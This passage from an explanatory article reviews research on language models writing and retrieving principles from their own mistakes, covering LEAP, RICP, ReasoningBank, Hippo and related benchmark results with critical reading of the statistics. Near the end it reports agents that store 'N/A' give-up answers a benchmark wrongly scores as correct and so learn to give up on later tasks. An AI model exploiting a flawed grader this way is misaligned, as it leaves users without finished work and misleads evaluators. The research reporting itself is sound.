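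GPT-4's rise from 93.6% to 94.2% on GSM8K is about eight more problems out of 1,319. The standard error on that score is roughly 0.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. No model gained more than a point on either test, and the largest change in the table is Claude's drop of 1.6 points on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved in all eight of their comparisons, which is mild evidence of a small benefit for those two models, but Claude and Gemini improved in only two of their eight.

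LEAP's wins on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, were mostly on the 14 tasks that the researchers selected as showing the most meaningful differences. On those tasks, LEAP beat the baseline in 37 of 42 combinations of task and model, counting a win if either of its two versions did better. On the other 13 tasks, counted the same way, it won 10 of 39 combinations, tied 12 and lost 17. Some of the ties were unavoidable because GPT-4 already scored 100%.

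The published lists help explain the uneven results. For multi-step arithmetic, GPT-4 wrote useful reminders, such as that subtracting a negative number means adding. For a task about tracking objects that people swap, it wrote that answers should be engaging and "stimulate further discussion or thought". GPT-4 already solved that task almost perfectly, so it may have had no mistakes to learn from and filled the list with platitudes. One list for a logic task includes a rule to limit the principles to eight, which repeats an instruction from the prompt.

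LEAP helped GPT-4 far more with reading comprehension than with mathematics. On DROP, a test with numerical questions about passages of text, GPT-4's score rose from 72.1% to 79.6%. One of its lessons was to take facts directly from the passage where possible, but another was to end with a single number in the required format, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting.

LEAP did not help the open models that Zhang and colleagues tried. According to the researchers, these models wrote useful principles but did not follow them. Llama-2-chat-70B scored 52.5% on GSM8K with examples alone and 47.0% with its own condensed list of principles added. Replacing that list with one from GPT-4 raised the score only to 51.0%. On some other tasks, the added text led Llama to repeat the formatting instructions or make up new questions instead of answering.

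It is also unclear how much a written lesson adds to the examples behind it. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier method, which only shows the model right and wrong solutions, did no better than ordinary examples, and they concluded that stating the principle was the key step. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) challenges this view. Models in that study saw wrong answers beside right ones, with no explanation of the difference, and then wrote corrections for new answers. People rated these corrections about as highly as ones written with sample explanations in the prompt. A model may therefore learn the lesson from the contrast alone, although a written principle is easier for people to inspect and takes up less of the prompt.

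### Choosing lessons for each question

Another weakness of a fixed list is that most of its advice won't apply to any one question. On HotpotQA, one of Gemini Pro's lessons was to consider all the professions that two people share, which is sensible for the example it came from but useless for most other questions. Gemini Pro's accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.7% with the uncondensed lessons, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to lessons that were wordy, repetitive and too closely tied to their examples.

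*Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RICP, a method that keeps a short fixed list of lessons and adds others chosen for each question. A student model, GPT-3.5-Turbo or Qwen-Turbo, answers the questions, and a stronger teacher model, GPT-4-Turbo, analyses the student's mistakes.

One of their test questions shows how the steps fit together. Ashley's pizza delivery costs $15, and she wants to tip 1/5 of the amount she ordered. How much should she give the delivery man in total? On its own, GPT-3.5 answered with only the tip, $3, instead of the total, $18.

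RICP does most of its work before it receives a new question. It stores the 1,622 mistakes GPT-3.5 makes on the GSM8K training problems. For each mistake, a teacher model writes a short reason, such as "Overlooking Details", and several insights, which give more specific advice on avoiding the error.

A program then turns the reasons into embeddings and sorts the mistakes with K-means clustering. This method assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The teacher reads a sample from each group and writes the task-level principles, which accompany every mathematics question. One of the five principles is to "keep track of all elements in the problem".

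Given the pizza question, the program looks in each group for the past mistakes whose questions are closest to it in meaning. It collects the insights attached to those mistakes, clusters them to remove near-duplicates, and samples a few from each cluster to use as the question-level principles. One principle for the pizza question was to check that a calculation includes every component, "such as base fees or penalties". The pizza question has no penalties, so the insight probably came from a problem about some other charge.

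GPT-3.5 then received both sets of principles with the question. It calculated the $3 tip, added the $15 for the pizza and answered $18. The teacher wasn't used at this stage, so the only extra computation for each answer came from searching the store and processing a longer prompt. The example doesn't show which principle made the difference, because the fixed list and the retrieved insight both included a warning against leaving something out.

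### What RICP added with and without worked examples

Sun and colleagues tested RICP on four sets of mathematics problems, each with 1,000 questions except AQuA, which had 428. The lessons for all four came from mistakes on GSM8K, so the other three sets also tested whether lessons carry over to different problems. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy when it reasoned step by step, with either no worked examples in the prompt or a small fixed set of them.

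| Test | No examples | No examples, RICP | Examples | Examples, RICP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 74.7% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| SVAMP | 68.8% | 74.4% | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| MathQA | 33.5% | 39.3% | 41.3% | 43.1% |
| AQuA | 31.1% | 38.1% | 36.0% | 40.2% |

RICP added about six points without examples, and between one and four with them. Sun and colleagues think the examples already help a model avoid some of the mistakes that the principles address. On every test except AQuA, examples alone did better than principles alone. A developer who already has a few good worked solutions can therefore expect a smaller benefit from RICP. On GSM8K, adding it to the examples produced ten more correct answers out of 1,000.

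The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Qwen-Turbo gained about two points on average with or without the examples. GPT-3.5 gained 6.8 points on AQuA when given examples that the researchers had retrieved and selected for their long solutions.

RICP improved scores much more consistently than LEAP did. Across both student models and five kinds of prompt, it raised 39 of 40 mathematics scores, and the only loss was 0.2 points. But compared with LEAP, RICP also draws on more than a thousand mistakes instead of a few dozen, uses a stronger model to analyse them, and retrieves lessons for each question. Sun and colleagues did not run LEAP on the same tests, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

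### Does it matter which lessons the model sees?

Sun and colleagues tested retrieval more directly by keeping the store and the teacher the same but giving the student insights from randomly chosen mistakes instead of the most similar ones. On GSM8K and AQuA, similar mistakes worked better than random ones with every kind of prompt. The student sometimes did worse with random insights than with no principles. The researchers suggest that irrelevant advice in the prompt can confuse a model.

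They also removed parts of RICP one at a time, using GPT-3.5 on MathQA and on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Every removal lowered accuracy. Removing the question-level principles, which left only the fixed list, caused a marked drop in some settings. Removing the fixed list reduced accuracy less, probably because the retrieved insights contained much of the same guidance. Removing the clustering hurt accuracy because the principles then covered fewer kinds of error.

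With Qwen-Turbo, accuracy was highest when the numbers of similar questions, insights and clusters were each set to a middle value. Too few insights could leave out what the question needed, while adding too many brought in irrelevant or repetitive advice.

Sun and colleagues report the same pattern for the size of the store, but there the evidence is thin. They tried six sizes on LogiQA with four kinds of prompt. Averaging the four gives the following:

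| Mistakes in the store | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 46.8% |
| 1,000 | 48.1% |
| 1,500 | 48.2% |
| 2,000 | 46.3% |
| 2,500 | 47.0% |
| 3,000 | 47.6% |

Accuracy is highest for mid-sized stores, falls at 2,000, and then starts to recover. The scores span about two points, roughly one standard error for a single score on LogiQA's 638 questions, so they can't establish that a larger store harms a model. Later work on much larger libraries addresses that question.

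### Who wrote the lessons?

In RICP, a stronger teacher model writes the principles that the student model uses. GPT-4-Turbo's explanation of a mistake may contain mathematics that GPT-3.5 could not have supplied, so part of the improvement may come from the teacher's knowledge. Sun and colleagues list this as a limitation and say the teacher has to be significantly more advanced than the student. They did not test a student that analysed its own mistakes.

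In the earlier work on HtT, Zhu and colleagues compared giving GPT-3.5 the rules it had learned itself with giving it the rules GPT-4 had learned. They had GPT-3.5 look up rules either in the middle of its reasoning or through a separate prompt for each look-up. They also added a third task, in which the model had to work out how one list of numbers turned into another.

| GPT-3.5's task | No library | Its own rules | GPT-4's rules |
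|---|---|---|---|
| Family relationships | 21.2% | 37.6% | 48.4% |
| Family relationships, separate look-up | 24.1% | 40.5% | 38.1% |
| Addition in unusual bases | 20.8% | 24.1% | 23.7% |
| Addition, separate look-up | 20.5% | 22.1% | 32.2% |
| Lists of numbers | 28.1% | 46.6% | 58.0% |

In the first and last rows, GPT-3.5's own rules produced about 60% of the gain that GPT-4's rules did. A model can therefore learn useful rules on its own, but in these cases rules from a stronger model would have made the method look much better. On the addition problems, GPT-3.5's own rules barely helped, and GPT-4's rules helped only with the separate look-up. Zhu and colleagues found that without it, GPT-3.5 tended to fall back on the decimal sums it already knew. Llama may have failed to benefit from GPT-4's lessons in LEAP because it, too, didn't apply them.

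A later method, *PRICoT* (Yamazaki, Takeda and colleagues, 2025), keeps the retrieval but removes the teacher. GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, each learned from their own attempts at a few hundred questions with known answers. After each attempt, the model wrote one sentence giving a general strategy for similar problems if it had been right, or a way to avoid similar mistakes if it had been wrong.

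PRICoT also looks for similar problems by comparing the full reasoning as well as the question. This could help to distinguish two questions about trains that need different methods. Because the search uses the reasoning, the model has to answer each new question once before the search can begin. The program then retrieves the sentences attached to the three most similar attempts, or three successes and three failures in the combined version. The model reads them and reconsiders its first answer.

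| Test and model | Single answer | Lessons from failures | Strategies from successes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, GPT-4o | 82.7% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 84.5% |
| AQuA, GPT-4o-mini | 80.2% | 80.4% | 81.5% | 81.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o | 49.0% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 50.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o-mini | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 45.6% |

The gains are small. GPT-4o improved by 1.8 points on AQuA, or about five of 254 questions, and by at most about four of 198 questions on GPQA-Diamond. With a simpler prompt that only told it to think step by step, GPT-4o already scored 49.8% on GPQA-Diamond. On two broader tests, the principles added half a point or less. These models also started with much higher scores than RICP's students, so they had fewer mistakes left to fix on AQuA.

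Strategies from successes did better than lessons from failures in all four rows, so mistakes are not the only useful source of principles. A method that discards every correct attempt, as LEAP and RICP do, may lose useful strategies. Increasing the number of retrieved principles from one to four of each kind made accuracy on GPQA-Diamond steadier but did not raise it significantly.

Even these small gains may not come from the principles, because the model answers twice with PRICoT but only once with the baseline prompts. Yamazaki and colleagues did not report what happens when a model reconsiders its answer with no principles, with random ones or with the same fixed list every time.

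The best evidence for retrieval is RICP's comparison of similar and random mistakes, in which only the choice of insights changed. It shows that the choice matters when a strong teacher has written the insights for a weaker student. HtT shows that a model can use its own rules, and uses them better when they are easy to find. None of these experiments compares similar and random principles that a model has written for itself, so they don't show how much retrieval helps without a teacher.

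## Do self-derived principles still help models trained to reason?

The results from LEAP and RICP may not carry over to reasoning models. GPT-3.5 needed a reminder to add the price of the pizza to the tip, but a reasoning model is more likely to catch such an omission in its long chain of thought. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes research in which reasoning models already criticised and reflected on their own work. Well-timed advice may still help, though. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), prompting models to reconsider when they were uncertain raised their accuracy.

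Principles could also shorten a model's reasoning. A reasoning model may write thousands of words for one answer and derive the same formula again for every problem that needs it. A stored principle could save some of that writing even if the final answer stays the same, so researchers now measure the length of the reasoning as well as its accuracy.

### How a model builds a handbook of "behaviours"

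Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Reuse*, had a reasoning model turn its past work into short notes that they call behaviours. The work took place at Meta and mostly used R1-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The model received three prompts in turn:

1. Solve the problem step by step.
2. Reflect on the solution, looking for mistakes and for general techniques that would have prevented them or shortened the work.
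3. Name each technique and describe it in one line.

One entry, "systematic_counting", advises counting possibilities digit by digit to avoid missing any or counting any twice. Many entries are principles like this one, but some are only formulas, such as the one for the area of a circle.

The main test used the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 30 problems a year. The model attempted each of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023 16 times, which produced a library of 1,457 behaviours. For each problem from 2024 or 2025, a program used embeddings to find the 40 behaviours closest to the problem and put them in the prompt. For the MATH test, the researchers built a library of 785 behaviours from 1,000 training problems and retrieved them by topic, so a geometry question came with the geometry behaviours.

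Hypotheses-to-Theories kept only rules that usually accompanied right answers, but Didolkar and colleagues' method has no such filter. For MATH, they kept behaviours from wrong solutions as well as right ones, and the model judged its own work without a reference answer.

One MATH question asks for the probability that the product of two dice rolls is a multiple of 5, which happens when either die shows a 5. The model recalled the inclusion-exclusion behaviour of subtracting the overlap between two events when adding their probabilities. Each die shows a 5 in 6 of the 36 cases, and both do in one, so the answer is 6/36 + 6/36 − 1/36 = 11/36.

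### Does the reasoning get shorter?

With behaviours in the prompt, R1-Llama-70B and Qwen3-32B generated up to 46% fewer tokens at similar or slightly better accuracy. The behaviours make the prompt longer, but companies usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes.

The main experiments don't compare these behaviours with randomly chosen ones, or with a simple instruction to be brief. A later paper, *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), shows why the second comparison matters. In that study, a strong model, Gemini Flash, summarised solutions to 93,000 maths problems as "skill cards". Each card lists when a technique applies, what to do, what to avoid and what to check. For each new problem, a keyword search added the best-matching card to the prompt.

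| Model | Accuracy without card | Accuracy with card | Tokens without card | Tokens with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.8% | 95.5% | 7,490 | 6,106 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 Pro | 95.1% | 94.9% | 3,453 | 1,411 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 93.7% | 1,257 | 976 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 61.4% | 819 | 650 |

Accuracy hardly changed for the three stronger models, while the number of tokens fell by 18% to 59%. But the cards weren't the only change, because the default prompt for Doubao also set a token limit and the one for GPT-OSS allowed at most five words per step of thinking. In a separate test of 1,000 maths problems with a newer Doubao model, the average token count was 2,240 with or without a card from the same keyword search, and accuracy fell from 95.9% to 95.5% with a card.

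Still, the cards seem to help the model stay accurate when it writes less. When GPT-OSS received the five-word limit without a card, its accuracy on the hardest problems fell below that of the unrestricted model. With a card, its accuracy stayed level or improved. Zhao and colleagues define the hardest problems as those on which the unrestricted model wrote the most, in some comparisons more than 10,000 tokens. Since GPT-OSS averaged 1,257 tokens, that group must be small.

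The reduction in output length was smaller on competition problems from other sources. Zhao and colleagues built a second library from 7,616 contest problems and tested five models on 120 questions from AIME and another competition. The average change in accuracy ranged from −1.1 to +1.9 points. Four models wrote 5% to 18% less, and Gemini wrote 9% more.

### Behaviours from the same question

In the second use of behaviours, Didolkar and colleagues tested whether R1-Llama-70B could improve its own answers to AIME 2024. The model made 16 short attempts at a question, drew behaviours from them, and tried the question again with those behaviours in the prompt. They compared this method with critique-and-revise, in which the model reads one earlier attempt and tries to improve it.

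Accuracy was up to 10% higher with the behaviours than with critique-and-revise, and the gap was largest when the model could write up to 16,384 tokens. This time the behaviours made the reasoning longer. The comparison gave them an advantage, because they condense 16 attempts while critique-and-revise starts from one. Since the behaviours came from the question the model was about to answer, the result shows that a model can make good notes on a problem, but not that those notes help with other problems.

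The third use was fine-tuning. R1-Llama-70B solved a set of training problems and wrote behaviours for each one. It then solved each problem again with that problem's behaviours in the prompt. The researchers trained four smaller models on the second set of solutions, leaving out the behaviours, and compared them with copies trained on ordinary solutions.

Models trained on the behaviour-guided solutions scored higher on AIME at almost every token limit, and their answers were shorter. More accurate training data can't explain much of the improvement, because 44.4% of the behaviour-guided solutions matched the reference answers, compared with 42.7% of the ordinary ones. Shorter reasoning may explain more, because it made a model more likely to finish within the tests' limit of at most 8,192 tokens per answer. A comparison with models trained on solutions shortened in some other way would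 have been useful.

*Externalise the Memory* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for an agent that acts in a physical setting. Before training, the researchers predicted that a model trained on actions and retrieved lessons would succeed at least 10 percentage points more often than one trained on actions alone. It did not, and in one check its success rate was two points lower. The researchers withdrew the claim that the lessons had passed into the weights, but said the test was too weak to rule out an effect.

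### Replacing a number with a written comparison

Developers often train reasoning models with a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates an "advantage", which measures how much better the answer is than the others in its group:

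Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose two of five answers are right. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.6/0.49, or about 1.22, and each wrong one about −0.82. Training changes the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group.

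Yuzheng Cai, Siqi Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, replace this number with text and leave the weights alone. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, used 100 maths problems with known answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model attempts each problem five times, with its current list of lessons in the prompt.
2. If some attempts are right and others wrong, the model summarises each one, knowing the correct answer.
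3. It compares the five summaries, explains why some attempts worked, and proposes lessons to add, edit or delete.
4. After all 100 problems, it reviews the proposals together and revises the list, merging lessons that overlap.

The model goes through the problems three times. In the version where it could run Python code, it ended with 48 lessons, one of which was to test an ambiguous scoring rule on small examples. The whole list goes into the prompt for every new question, so the method is closer to LEAP's fixed list than to retrieval.

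| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, no tools | 68.6% | 72.6% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, with Python | 80.0% | 82.7% | 67.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with Python | 71.0% | 73.1% | 61.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off, with Python | 29.1% | 33.5% | 19.5% | 25.4% |

Every score went up. The largest gain for a DeepSeek model, 5.4 points on AIME 2025, is about 1.6 more problems solved out of 30 per run. Without tools, the gain on the same test was a third of a problem. Cai and colleagues averaged 32 runs, which reduces the effect of luck in the model's answers but not in the choice of problems. Two or three problems that happened to suit the lessons could account for the whole difference. The same team's *Youtu-Agent* (2025) repeats the gains for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus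 with Python but does not test them on other problems.

Learning the lessons with Python cost about $18, which Cai and colleagues contrast with at least $10,000 to fine-tune a model with 32 billion weights. Their DeepSeek model scored higher than the fine-tuned ones, but it had scored 80.0% on AIME 2024 before it had any lessons. One fine-tuning method raised Qwen2.5-32B from 29.6% to 67.0% on that test, a much larger improvement than the 4.4 points that Qwen3-32B, starting from about the same score, gained from the lessons.

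These results are also weak evidence about reasoning models. The researchers switched off Qwen3's thinking mode and don't specify whether DeepSeek's was on. They tested one model that always reasons at length, QwQ-32B, on web searches, and its success rate on the first try fell from 27.5% to 25.5%. They suggest that the method needs a more capable model, but the drop amounts to one question out of 51.

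### What produced the gain?

Cai and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with Python.

| Lessons in the prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| Written without practice | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| From practice, without correct answers | 80.7% | 68.9% |
| From practice, one attempt per problem | 80.4% | 69.3% |
| Full method | 82.7% | 73.3% |

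Lessons the model wrote without practicing on problems did not improve its performance, even though it wrote as many as it had learned through the full method. The full method's improvement must therefore have come from working through the problems, not from having extra advice in the prompt.

Without the correct answers, the model could only compare its attempts with each other, for example by treating the most common answer as correct. The benefit then fell from 2.7 points to 0.7 on AIME 2024, and from 5.4 to 1.0 on AIME 2025. Although the model wrote the lessons itself, most of the gain therefore depended on answers supplied by people, which showed which attempts were worth imitating.

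Using one attempt per problem hurt about as much, even with the correct answers available. *CORE* (2026) found a similar pattern on four other tasks, where insights from comparing a failed attempt with a successful one worked better than insights from either alone. LEAP and RICP also showed the model a right solution beside a wrong one, but the right one came from the dataset. Here the model produced both, so comparing them could show which of its own choices led to the right answer.

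Tracing a correct answer to a particular lesson is harder. Cai and colleagues give the example of an AIME problem about two rectangles, 107 by 16 and 184 by 17. Each has a long side on the same line, and four of the corners lie on a circle. The task is to find the length CE, part of the first rectangle's long side. Without lessons, the model answered about 106.9. With them, it reached an equation with solutions 294 and 104. One lesson was to check that points fall within a segment and not on its extension. Since CE can't be longer than 107, the model discarded 294 and correctly answered 104.

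That lesson did help to choose between 294 and 104, but the first attempt had already gone wrong by placing the rectangles on the same side of the line instead of opposite sides. The researchers credit the correction to a lesson about interpreting phrases like "beyond B", which has nothing to do with sides. More careful checking would not have exposed the error either, because 106.9 satisfies every stated condition. It can be ruled out because AIME answers are always whole numbers. The model may have corrected the error simply by drawing the figure differently on another try.

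### Comparisons with empty and irrelevant advice

In medicine, a placebo separates the effect of a drug from the effect of taking a pill. The equivalent here is to replace the principles in the prompt with text that shouldn't help.

The clearest test of this kind is *VibeMemBench* (2026), which replaced coding agents' relevant experience with a short passage about a woman who cooks dumplings, sunny weather and a cat on a sofa. It ran three models from 2026 on 111 tasks, four times each. The success rate fell by 3.4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and by 0.7 points for both GLM-5 and Kimi K2.7 Code, all within the margin of error. Adding text alone therefore did not produce the gains that came with real experience. But the passage was not the same length as the experience it replaced, and it was so plainly irrelevant that a model could easily ignore it. A sensible principle meant for a different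 problem would be a harder test.

In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on maths and science. They used 32 million short procedures that the reasoning model QwQ-32B had extracted from solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The model under test began its chain of thought by describing a simpler, related problem, and a program retrieved procedures that matched the description. The model then made several attempts with each procedure, and the researchers scored the shorter attempts, because long reasoning often indicates uncertainty.

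The baseline used the same number of attempts and the same preference for short ones, but no procedures. In the placebo version, the model still described a related problem but received an empty hint.

| Model and test | No procedures | Empty hint | Retrieved procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-7B, AIME 2024 | 64.7% | 54.7% | 75.8% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, GPQA-Diamond | 50.2% | 51.1% | 54.2% |
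| R1-Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 55.5% | 57.5% |
| R1-Llama-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 44.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% |

The procedures beat the empty hint in all four rows, but only OpenThinker's result on AIME is large. R1-Llama-8B's lead on AIME is about half a problem. Comparing against an empty hint also can't show whether the procedure has to fit the problem, and one of the paper's own success stories suggests it may not. The model had to find the total number of students in a school where 834 students made up two-thirds. It received a procedure for dividing 3.6 by 1.6 by first removing the decimals, although the problem has no decimals. The model multiplied 834 by 3/2 and got the right answer, 1,251, as it might well have done without help.

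Poorly matched advice can reduce accuracy. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B one of 39 general problem-solving strategies from an earlier project, its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 66.7% on AIME 2024 and from 58.6% to 48.3% on AIME 2025. The 32 million procedures raised the AIME 2025 score to 76.7%, but so did ordinary web pages from a Google search, so the benefit on that test was not specific to advice about how to reason.

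Zhao and colleagues also found that the form of the retrieved text matters. On a fixed set of 500 maths problems, GPT-OSS scored 90.6% with no retrieval, 87.2% with a worked example and 86.2% with a free-form summary of an earlier solution. Cards matched the score without retrieval only when the library was large, reaching 90.8% with 60,000 cards and 91.2% with all 93,000. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so the cards did not clearly help, but the free-form summaries probably lowered the score.

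*GitOfThoughts* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not trained to reason at length, on 500 MATH problems with three similar worked solutions in its prompt. No retrieval method did significantly better than an empty memory, but taking the most common of five answers did significantly better, by 3.4 points. Worked solutions aren't principles, but the experiment shows that taking the most common answer can be a strong baseline, so any method that lets a model answer several times should be compared with it.

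### Does advice help less as models improve?

Wu and colleagues tested advice under more favorable conditions, with a stronger model, GPT-5.2, writing it for each problem. The advice described a general approach but included no calculations or answer. On AIME 2024, it raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model by 16.7 points and that of an 8-billion-parameter one by 9 points. QwQ-32B, the strongest of the three, lost 2.3 points, which is less than one problem. It gained 7.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, so advice could still help it on other problems.

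Training can also make a library of principles redundant. Wu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model whose training data probably included much of the material behind their procedures. Compared with the same number of attempts without retrieval, retrieving the procedures raised its score by 1.6 points on AIME 2024, lowered it by 1.4 on GPQA-Diamond and made no difference in programming. A model trained on thousands of similar problems may already have learned most of what the principles contain.

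For stronger models, the best evidence comes from agents that write their own "skills", which are folders of instructions that sometimes include code. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such agents on 87 practical tasks with no skills, with skills they wrote themselves, and with skills that people had selected.

| Model | Success without skills | Change with self-written skills | Change with human-selected skills |
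|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |

The models were clearly able to use good instructions, but they performed worse with instructions they wrote themselves. Li and colleagues found that agents sometimes failed to open the skills they had written, spent effort writing skills when they needed that effort for the task, or confidently wrote down something false.

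Two studies of financial tasks found that self-written skills did no harm but helped little. In *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), they raised the average score by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.011. Curated skills, some of which included tested programs for the calculations, raised it by 0.162. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), agents loaded their own skills in nearly all runs. This used extra time and prompt space but rarely made the agents more accurate.

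The agents in *SkillsBench* wrote their skills before attempting the task, and DeepSeek also wrote the lessons that had no effect on AIME beforehand. These results are therefore weak evidence about principles drawn from practice with known answers, but they show that a very capable model doesn't reliably produce useful advice when simply asked for it.

### When the tests run out of room

The maths tests behind most of these results are now too easy to show whether self-derived principles help the strongest models. *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (2026) reports that two models already scored 96.7% and 93.3% on AIME 2025 (29 and 28 of 30 problems) when the most common of 64 answers was used. The first model could gain at most 3.3 points, so it could not match DeepSeek's 5.4-point gain however good its principles were.

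Both models did improve further by keeping short notes on what had worked and what to avoid, but these notes were on earlier attempts at the same problem, as in the second use of behaviours. It remains unknown whether principles that a frontier model derives from one set of problems would help it with others that it can't yet solve. Such a model might write better principles than its predecessors did, or it might already know everything it would write down. The studies above also didn't include the most direct placebo test for a reasoning model, which would compare its own best-matching principles with others drawn at random from the same library.

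Even when a model's accuracy has no room to improve, it can still use fewer tokens. Developers could run that placebo test on a current frontier model and count the tokens it writes, keeping the instruction about brevity the same in every version. If random principles shortened the reasoning as much as relevant ones, the reduction would not come from reusing what the model had learned.

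## What happens as a store of principles grows?

Most of the libraries described so far stopped changing before the test began. An agent is a model that carries out a task through many actions, such as clicking on web pages or running commands, and it can add to its store after every task. After several hundred tasks, the store may hold hundreds of principles, some of them wrong, outdated or repetitive. The agent can't read them all each time, and in RICP's experiments, too much retrieved advice seemed to do harm.

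### Learning from the agent's own attempts

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a store that an agent builds for itself. Most of the researchers worked at Google. The agent starts with an empty store and receives tasks one at a time. After each task:

1. The model judges its own attempt. It reads the request, the actions, the final state of the web page and the agent's reply, then answers "success" or "failure". It has no reference answer.
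2. If it chose "success", it explains why the attempt worked. If it chose "failure", it looks for the cause and a way to prevent it.
3. It writes up to three strategies, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice.
4. A program adds the strategies to the store without looking for duplicates or contradictions.

For a new task, the program finds the past task with the most similar request and puts its strategies in the prompt. In one example, a user asked for the date of their first purchase on a shopping site. Without the store, the agent looked only at a table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. With the store, the agent followed a stored hint to open the full order history and found the right date.

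On WebArena, a set of 684 tasks on simulated websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents also needed fewer steps.

Ouyang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered on the 187 shopping tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 46.5% when it stored strategies only from successes, and on 49.7% when it also stored lessons from failures. The difference is six tasks, which is weak evidence that the failures helped. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), an earlier method that extracts routines from successful attempts, fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when the researchers added failures. A failed attempt contains no routine worth copying, so it is useful only if the model works out what went wrong.

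The researchers also varied how many past tasks the program retrieved:

| Past tasks retrieved | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39.0% |
| 1 | 49.7% |
| 2 | 46.0% |
| 3 | 45.5% |
| 4 | 44.4% |

Each past task can supply up to three strategies, so the best setting still gave the agent several pieces of advice. The standard error is about 3.7 points, so the drop from one task to two could be due to chance. But the score fell with each further task, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra strategies introduce conflicts or noise.

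### What happens after several hundred tasks

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, ran ReasoningBank and AWM on a long sequence of programming tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. At intervals, they tested the agent on the first 50 tasks of the sequence and on 50 tasks outside it. Both methods helped at first, but as their stores grew, the agent did worse than one with no store on both sets of tasks. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports a similar decline in performance on earlier tasks for two small models that kept updating a store of strategies.

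Song and colleagues' own method, Hippo, is more selective. The agent attempts each learning task eight times, and a judge checks both whether it succeeded and whether its reasoning was sound. If all eight attempts pass, the store does not change. Otherwise, the model compares the attempts, writes a lesson that includes when to use it, and checks the lesson against similar entries. It can then add entries and delete those they replace.

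After 400 tasks, Hippo's store had 83 entries, compared with 270 for AWM and 665 for ReasoningBank. Hippo succeeded on 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, while the better of the two older methods scored 62% and 60%. A version of Hippo that only added entries scored 14 points lower on the early tasks and 16 points lower on the unseen ones, so deleting and replacing entries accounts for much of Hippo's lead. The experiment used only one task order, and a single task changes a score by two points.

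Song and colleagues also ran ReasoningBank on WebArena with four newer models. ReasoningBank raised the models' success rates by only 0.2 to 1.5 points, even though the researchers gave it the official results and reference answers when it wrote its strategies. Hippo raised them by 7.4 to 8.7 points, so these models could still benefit from stored advice.

Song and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline but did not test them separately. New entries may crowd useful older ones out of the prompt, and the agent may keep retrieving misleading entries. Other experiments point to three kinds of failure: an agent can store and reuse a wrong rule, apply a right rule where it does not hold, or lose a good rule when it condenses its notes. All of these problems make an agent less useful, even when everyone agrees on what it should do. Stored experience can also make an agent less safe, which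 is a separate problem.

### A wrong rule that the agent stores and reuses

An agent that gives up a search too early, or whose search crashes, may answer "N/A". Song and colleagues found that WebArena sometimes marks this answer as correct. If the agent then stores the attempt as a success, it learns to give up on later tasks too. When the researchers replaced Hippo's judge with plain success and failure labels, the success rate fell by 1.8% to 8.5%, depending on the website. The largest drop was on the map site, where most of these false successes occurred.

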